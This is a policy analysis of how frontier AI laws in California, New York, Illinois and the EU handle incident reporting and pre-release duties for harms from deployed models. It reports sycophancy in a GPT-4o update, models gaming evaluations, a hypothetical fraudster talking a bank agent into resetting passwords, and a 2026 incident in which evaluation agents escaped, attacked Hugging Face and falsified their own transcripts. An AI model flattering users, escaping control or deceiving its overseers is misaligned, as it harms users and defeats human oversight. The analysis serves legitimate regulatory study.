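# Do developers' incident reports and pre-release duties capture the harms of AI in use?

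## How a model reaches the public, and what it takes for a law to capture a harm

Frontier AI laws regulate developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer medical questions and hold a conversation without separate training for each task. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed such laws since 2024. Each requires developers to publish or file documents about a model's safety before or at release, and to report certain serious incidents to a public authority afterwards.

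Harm from AI often occurs in products that other companies build and in places the developer never sees. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list among recent cases a $25.6 million financial scam, help with planning explosives attacks, and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. California's legislators were at least partly concerned with the effects of AI in use. The state's statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that include one that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the impacts of AI after deployment. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned before the statute, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some substantial harms through,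 so authorities need a way to learn what goes wrong in practice. Whether developers' reports can serve that purpose depends on which parties come between the developer and the harm, and on what conditions trigger a report.

Two of the four laws considered here already apply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the amended form that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois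 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements on safety frameworks and audits don't apply until 2028. The AI Act also contains rules for AI products and the organisations that use them. The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but the EU has since postponed them.

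### From the training run to the bank's customer

A hypothetical bank with customers in California, New York and Ireland wants an AI agent on its website that can answer questions, reset passwords and move money between a customer's accounts. The bank does not intend to train a model, so it buys one indirectly, two steps removed from the model's developer.

The developer trains the model, producing a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer then offers the model to other companies through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers, and through a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power. A product company buys access, writes the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, connects it to account software and fee tables, adds a chat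 window and sells the result to banks. This product built around the model is called a system. The bank that uses the system in its own service is the deployer, and the customer who types into the chat window is the user. There may also be an affected person who never used the agent, such as an account holder whose savings disappear after a stranger talks the agent into resetting her password.

The same weights can be used in the bank's agent, a homework tutor and a recruitment tool, and a fault can lie in the weights or in the rest of the product. If the agent quotes the wrong overdraft fee, the customer can't tell whether the model misread a correct table or the product company loaded last year's table.

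EU law makes this division too. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats the upstream company as the provider of the model and says that the downstream company that integrates it may be the provider of the system. Each provider has its own obligations. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is still the model's provider. On its AI Act help pages, the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it usually has an interface. The bank's agent would therefore fall under both sets of rules, with a different company responsible for complying with each.

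Release and deployment are also separate events, but the American definitions of "deploy" obscure the difference. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. The developer has therefore "deployed" its model once the product company can call it through the API, perhaps a year before the bank's agent answers its first customer. "Release" is the clearer word for that earlier moment. The Commission's guidelines count many routes as a first release on the EU market, including an API, a cloud service, a public download, a copy on the customer's own machines and a chatbot on a website. The route matters later because a developer that runs the model on its own servers handles the requests, while one that has published the weights for download may see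 nothing of how the model is used.

Some harm occurs before release or inside the developer's company, for instance when a model breaks out of a test environment or damages the company's systems. The developer is usually the first to notice such harm, and the American laws address it directly. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU draws the line between internal use and release a little differently, since the Commission treats a model as released if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. Deployment harms are the remaining harms, which arise while a released model is in use outside its developer's own training and testing.

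### The kinds of deployment harm

Deployment harms differ in how quickly they occur, how widely they spread and what causes them. Four things that could go wrong at the bank show these differences.

| What happens | Pace | Who bears it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster persuades the agent to reset a stranger's password and empties her account | Sudden | One person | Misuse |
| After a model update, the agent sends thousands of payments twice over a weekend | Sudden | Many people | Malfunction |
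| The agent mentions hardship relief less often to customers who write poor English, and over a year they pay more in fees | Gradual | Many people, a little each | Ordinary use |
| A customer in debt relies on the agent's encouraging answers and takes out one overdraft after another | Gradual | One person | Ordinary use |

The third and fourth rows are awkward cases because nobody attacked the agent and nothing broke. Each conversation might look acceptable on its own, and the third harm exists only as a difference between two groups of customers, which someone has to compute. That unequal treatment could be called a malfunction, since the boundary is blurred, but nothing would trigger an alert either way. SB 53's findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" but have no equivalent for ordinary use.

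Wei and Heim describe harm as developing in stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation exposes the hazard to the outside world, and an incident is either a near miss or a harm event. At the bank, the hazard is an agent that can reset passwords without a second check, and opening the chat window to the public creates the situation. A fraudulent reset is a near miss if a clerk spots it in time and a harm event if the money is stolen. Both provide much the same information about the agent, but if only harm events are reported, that information comes later, after someone has lost money.

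### Five conditions for capture

A law captures a harm when a legal duty brings that harm to an authority that can act on it. For the developer duties to do this, five things must hold together:

1. The law covers the actor.
2. The law covers the model.
3. The event fits the law's definition of an incident.
4. The covered actor learns of the event and connects it to the model.
5. The report reaches someone who can act.

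A failure at any one point is enough to lose the harm, unless some other law picks it up.

The bank example fails the first condition. The bank receives the complaints, and the product company knows how it configured the agent, but neither trained the model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that SB 53 and RAISE impose obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have bound compute providers and auditors. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also places its reporting duty on the "frontier developer." All three states require every frontier developer to report, but only those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million face civil penalties for failing to do so. In Europe, the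 terms on which a model is supplied can determine who is covered. If the developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use there, but the product company builds it into the bank's agent and offers that agent in Ireland anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the product company as the model's provider.

Whether a law covers a model depends mainly on training compute. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk, which triggers the incident duties. A model between those figures could make the same mistake for a customer in Dublin and a customer in Sacramento, but it would be covered only in Dublin. Neither threshold measures how many people rely on a model. A bank that wants routine questions answered cheaply has good reason to choose a small model, and SB 53 encourages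 but does not require developers to report incidents with models below its threshold. The EU is more flexible, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk and can remove that designation from a larger one if the provider shows that it lacks the relevant capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues point to a threshold based on downstream impact, measured in users, which would suit a customer-service agent far better.

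The event must also fit the law's definition. The American definitions centre on catastrophes in which a single incident of certain listed kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If the doubled payments cost 20,000 customers $300 each, the total is $6 million, or 0.6% of the monetary threshold. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, and overcharging that builds up over a year has no obvious date. The clerk's near miss would not count either. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes serious harm to property or to fundamental rights, with no numerical floor in METR's summary, so the unequal treatment of customers might qualify.

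Even if a harm is large enough to report, the developer must learn of it and recognise that its own model was involved. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. In the amending bill of the New York State Senate (2026), the 72-hour deadline runs from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has, so under either rule a developer that learns nothing owes no report. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they identify critical incidents, but the reporting sections of these laws don't require them to gather complaints from companies like the bank. SB 53 does require developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but this is of little use to a customer who sees only the bank's logo and doesn't know whose model is answering. If complaints reach the developer, someone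 must still work out whether the model, the product company's instructions or the bank's own data caused the trouble. The cause matters for the legal result as well as the repair, because SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's governor foresaw a version of this difficulty. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, she envisaged that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This allowance is fair to the developer, but the company that holds the missing facts has no duty to supply them.

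The last condition concerns which agency receives the report. In California it is the Office of Emergency Services, which does not oversee banks. The office may share reports with other state agencies or the federal government, but it does not have to. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the bank's customers could not use that law to read them. New York sends reports to an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. That happens to help in this example, but it would not help a hospital or a school. Bommasani and colleagues expected existing regulators to use their current powers to deal with many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, but regulators can do so only if they receive the information.

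The woman who lost her savings has one route of her own, California's reporting mechanism, which is open to the public. The form would ask her to explain why her case qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it almost certainly does not. The Office of Emergency Services "may" review her report, but it must review those that developers submit.

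## What developers must do before and at release, and why lawmakers chose developers

Developers must meet most of the four laws' requirements before the bank's agent answers its first customer. The requirements differ in how much developers must find out about later use and in what they must give the companies that build on the model.

### California's framework and transparency report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts developers into two tiers. Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier developer. That total includes the developer's later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year count as "large".

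Developers in both tiers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer in the smaller tier need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework.

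That framework is the more demanding document, and only large developers must produce it. It describes how the company approaches ten matters, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of the weights, and the response to critical safety incidents. The statute lets developers decide the content. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and prescribes no test, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. The obvious weakness is that developers can make vague commitments, which are hard to break. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps a little, though it exempts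 statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The "intended uses" in the transparency report are the developer's prediction, at release, of how people will use the model. A developer might list customer service, which would cover the bank. The statute doesn't require the developer to find out whether people use the model that way, or to correct the list if they don't. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But a developer must publish a new transparency report only when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one, so it wouldn't have to publish one if a million people began using an unchanged model as a therapist. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

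SB 53 requires large developers to send the state only one kind of regular update on risk, a summary of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It requires no equivalent for use by customers, which is a strange gap in a law whose findings mention monitoring after deployment.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to give separate information to companies that build on their models. The product company that made the bank's agent can read the same web page as everyone else, after the developer has made the redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

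### What New York and Illinois add

New York copied most of this. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, requires a transparency report with the same contents and triggers, and again developers don't have to give anything specifically to companies building on the model. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A large developer also needs the state office's agreement to set its own schedule for internal-use summaries.

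New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but contains no information about how people use the model. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

Another clause in the New York act, which may matter more for deployment harms, lets the office that administers the act consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to ask developers what they have learned about their models in use, without waiting for the legislature. The scope of the power is unclear, since the act's examples concern follow-up after critical incidents and the transmission of frameworks.

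Illinois requires the same framework and transparency report, with the same "intended uses" and update rules, and adds an annual outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the act the Illinois General Assembly passed, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report online.

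METR describes this as a procedural audit, which checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. A developer that promised a weak test and ran it as promised could therefore pass. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor might still notice a failure to report incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the developer must follow the framework.

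Illinois's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from 1 January 2027. The report is supposed to summarise assessments made under a framework that the law doesn't require until a year later. This should make little practical difference, since California already requires such a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard.

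### What the EU requires, and what reaches the product company

The EU imposes two layers of duties. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, whether or not those models pose systemic risk. As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, it requires them to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to authorities on request. They must also maintain up-to-date information for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. This information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

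The company that makes the bank's agent has a right to information in Ireland that it doesn't have in California. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the technical means of integrating it, and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list test results or known failures. The general duty to explain the model's limitations may well require some of them, but a developer could fill in every item in the annex without mentioning that its model tends to agree with users who are wrong. The information goes to the product company, not the bank, and Article 53 does not oblige the product company to send anything back about how the model performs.

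Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The definition given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024).

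Most of the detail of the EU's requirements is in a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta has not signed the Code, so it must show that it complies by other adequate means. Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's capabilities, intended operation, risk assessment and safeguards, and justifies accepting the remaining systemic risk. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The American laws have no counterpart to the harmful manipulation category. The public gets a summary of the report only if publishing one is necessary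 to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies this chapter to models, not AI systems, but includes a principle that developers should assess a model in context. Its rules on updating go further than the American ones. A signatory must revise its model report if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. One of the Code's examples is a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. If a million new users came to a model for therapy, the developer might have to revise its report, but only if it noticed them and saw a systemic risk in what they were doing.

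### The argument for regulating developers

The case for placing these duties on developers assumes that few firms train the models that could cause a catastrophe, and that those firms know more about the models than anyone else. It also assumes that assessment before release can find the risks that matter, and that other law already covers the organisations that deploy AI.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan emphasize that there are few frontier firms. They argue that regulation should apply to the large companies that develop frontier models, and not primarily to individual models or uses. A company's security, internal experiments and general conduct all affect the risk, and a threshold based on a single model's training compute can go out of date quickly. California's legislators expressed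 a related wish in their findings, to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Regulating developers also has a practical advantage, since a developer that fixes a dangerous fault in its model can fix it for thousands of products at once.

Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, where companies had evidence of harm that the public lacked. That is a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, although they may know how a model was built without knowing what it does to a bank's customers. The hope of acting early was prominent in Illinois. The bill's sponsor, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law*, spoke of safeguards "before a preventable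 catastrophe occurs."

The statutes allow other laws to cover deployers. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, and New York expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. How much those other laws achieve varies by sector.

The claim about the small number of firms is fairly strong for the catastrophes that the American statutes define. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is expensive, so few companies can do it, and an authority can watch them much more closely than it could watch every business with a chatbot. But the list of companies may grow, or may leave out some that pose serious risks. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend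 each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to enact any change.

Revenue is an even rougher measure. A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on a model above the compute threshold and sell almost nothing that year. California would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to provide the one-page report and incident reports, but not a framework or a summary of catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, which would cover this company.

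Even a perfect list of dangerous developers would not show where harm occurs. The agent that mentions hardship relief less often to people who write poor English could run on a small, cheap model with no frontier capabilities. The scarcity of frontier developers is a good reason to make them responsible for catastrophic capabilities, but it does little to help a legislature decide who should watch for ordinary harms in a bank, a school or a clinic.

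### An update that passed its checks

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o is a useful test of whether assessment before release finds what matters. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional reliance.

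As usual, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety tests and a small trial of the new version with some users. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

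The cause seems to have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The trial had the same flaw as the training, since a measure of how much users like a model tends to favour sycophantic models.

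By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI could see a problem that its release process had missed. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

A test might have found the problem. Expert testers had partly identified it, and the failure was partly a decision to trust the numbers over them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good. But the case also shows that a developer can follow a careful release process and still check for the wrong things. OpenAI said it had come to realise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A list of intended uses written at GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 would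 probably have missed this too.

The release duties now in force would probably not have changed the outcome. If SB 53 had existed at the time, it would have required a transparency report only if the update counted as a "substantially modified version" of the model. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Any report would have had to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, and flattery falls far outside the statutory definition of that term. The EU Code's category of harmful manipulation comes closer, but it is uncertain whether it covers a model that tells individual users what they want to hear.

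### Why use departs from the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a more general "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. This problem is worse than an incomplete list of tests because more tests of the same kind may not solve it.

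Some of the gap would remain even if every model behaved identically in tests and in use. The first reason is that harm depends partly on where and how a model is used. A developer can and should check whether its model treats people differently when their English is poor. But the harm at the bank also depends on the fee table, the hardship policy, the product company's instructions and the mix of customers. The developer has none of these on release day, and the bank may change them every month afterwards.

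How much harm an error found in testing could do depends on the tools the model is later connected to. In a developer's test, a model that wrongly writes "I have reset your password" has only made a false statement. Once a product company connects the model to account software, the same mistake can give a thief access to someone's savings. A product company that can connect any selection from 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations, so the developer can test common ones but not all of them.

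Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights. Suppose the product company trains the model on two years of transcripts from a bank's debt-collection department, and the model learns not to mention hardship relief. The developer's evaluation then describes a different model from the one in use. The frontier rules probably don't require anyone to repeat the evaluation, either. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify or fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all the duties of a model provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of one third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would be about 3.3 × 10^25, an enormous amount for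 a company adapting a chatbot.

Testing before release can miss a rare fault that appears often once a model is widely used. Suppose a model gives dangerous encouragement in one conversation out of a million. A developer that tests it in 10,000 representative conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each of them had one conversation that week, the fault would appear about 500 times. Even if 10,000 independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, which at the same scale would allow 150,000 failures a week. Adversarial testing does better than random sampling because testers deliberately try to cause failures, but they have to know what kinds of failure to look for.

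### What assessment before release does well

These difficulties matter less when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. A bank's fee table has little bearing on whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network without supervision. Testers can give the model good tools, plenty of time and skilled operators, and see how far it gets. The EU Code takes a sensible approach to this. According to METR's summary, evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including versions with minimal safeguards where these exist and security allows, and the recommended access time is at least 20 business days. Testing a version without its usual refusals gives some idea of what a hostile user could obtain by getting around them or training them away.

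Such tests are more informative when they find something than when they don't. If a model completes a serious cyberattack in a test, the developer learns that the capability exists, whatever customers later do with the model. If the model fails, it may lack the capability, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have held back. Testing is still a reasonable way to look for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and similar laws define, and the premise about early assessment is much sounder for those risks than for sycophancy or unequal treatment.

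Developers can also test a model before release, which is especially important if they publish its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within about a day because the model ran on its own servers. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so for an open-weight model the assessment before release is the last one that can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation.

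## Which events developers must report

Developers must report only the events that each law defines as reportable. Many harms from models in use fall outside these definitions, so developers do not have to report them even if they know about them.

### California's four kinds of incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature gave the name "critical safety incident" to four kinds of event.

| Event | Harm required |
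|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | On the stricter reading, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

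For a risk to count as catastrophic, the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

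This list leaves out most crimes in which people use a model as a tool. A gang that directs a model through each step of a fraud is arguably supervising it, so even a $2 billion fraud might not qualify. Conventional explosives aren't on the list of weapons. The act also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models.

The act doesn't make entirely clear whether the harm itself has to reach the threshold. It refers to harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Someone could argue that this includes a chemical attack that might have killed hundreds but injured ten. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, takes the stricter view that the harm itself must reach the threshold, in recommendations published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Developers have a reason to prefer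 that reading too, because they would have fewer incidents to report.

Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person, but the act doesn't define the term. An agent that kept adjusting a hospital's drug pumps after staff told it to stop would probably count if a patient were hurt. A chatbot that encouraged a depressed user to injure himself probably wouldn't, because the developer could say the model was answering messages, as it was built to do.

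The deception category is the only one that doesn't require anyone to be harmed, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer. It wouldn't apply if the bank's agent hid failed payments from the bank's staff, because the bank is a deployer.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that thieves were using its stolen model to plan an attack, it would presumably call the police, but SB 53 would probably not impose the 24-hour deadline until someone had been hurt.

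The report can be very short. Under the text archived by AGORA, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the cause, the number of people affected, or the product in which the model was running. A developer that finds out more may amend its report but doesn't have to. LawAI objects that nothing in the act lets the Office of Emergency Services require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. This limit would matter a great deal for an incident at a bank or hospital, where the developer could need weeks to learn how someone else had set up the product.

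The emergency office (Cal OES) links to the portal for these reports on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are confidential, and before passing one to another part of government, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. It has no express power to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. From 1 January 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If no event meets the definition, the yearly report could be empty even after a year of serious deployment harms.

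### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois base their definitions on the same scale of catastrophe. The clearest difference between New York and California is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and may also start earlier there.

Suppose a developer has reasonable grounds by 3 March to believe that its model caused a reportable injury, and confirms this on 12 March. In New York the 72 hours start with the reasonable belief, so the report is due on 6 March. In California the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 12 March, which would give it until 27 March. New York's rule removes much of the advantage of investigating slowly.

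A faster deadline doesn't bring in any more events, though, and neither does Illinois's annual audit.

### The EU's wider definition

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49), under which an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

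- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to require a report. The words "directly or indirectly" also help include cases where the model was only part of the cause, as it often will be in a product that another company has built and configured.

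According to LawAI, "property" appears to mean physical objects in the context of AI systems. Customers of the hypothetical bank whose savings disappear or whose payments go out twice may therefore have suffered no harm to "property" under the definition. The definition is more likely to cover the agent that tells people with poor English less about hardship relief, provided that the unequal treatment breaches EU discrimination law. No American frontier law would count that unequal treatment as an incident.

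The definition fits models badly because the EU wrote it for AI systems. The original proposal for the AI Act covered systems with a specific intended purpose, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They reused the existing definition of a serious incident without adapting it. Read literally, that definition would leave out many cyberattacks, including some thefts of a model's weights, because they cause no physical damage or injury.

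The Commission has tried to fill this gap through its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. One of its examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment, possibly through the model's own actions. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks that only developers would otherwise know about. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a developer could challenge them.

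The voluntary Code of Practice takes the same approach to cybersecurity. Its Measure 9.3 also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
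| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code expressly includes mental health, so serious psychological harm to a chatbot user could count as a reportable incident. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. It must also describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, which is much more than California requires.

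### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 1,200 agents were involved, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity. A model that OpenAI didn't intend to release caused most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

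The breach happened during testing, so it helps examine how the laws define an incident, but it shows very little about whether the laws would capture harm from a released model in someone else's product. OpenAI owned the agents, ran the evaluation and held the logs, whereas the developer of the bank's model might have none of these advantages.

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

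This conclusion is hard to dispute under most of the definition. The agents attacked another company's computers without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control, which almost exactly matches the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the attack did not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and no public account reports damage close to $1 billion. The attack also looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it caused no bodily injury.

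Whether the deception category applies is less clear. Mission Local describes the act as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but the text excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computers. Unless it also designed the test to provoke them into deceiving OpenAI, the exclusion shouldn't apply to their false transcripts. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents hiding their conduct during a real cyberattack seems like fairly strong evidence that it did. Still, LawAI is right that a developer can't make this judgment with confidence, and the act provides no method for making it.

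SB 53 also may not have covered the main model, because public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. If OpenAI didn't, a report would have depended on what other models, such as Sol, had done.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe. Whether it had a legal duty to do so depends mainly on the Commission's wider reading. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's legal sense, and there was no sign of physical damage or of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves the Commission's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Most of the examples in the guidelines are attacks on a model, but they also include self-exfiltration, which a model carries out itself, so LawAI argues that the category also covers models as attackers.

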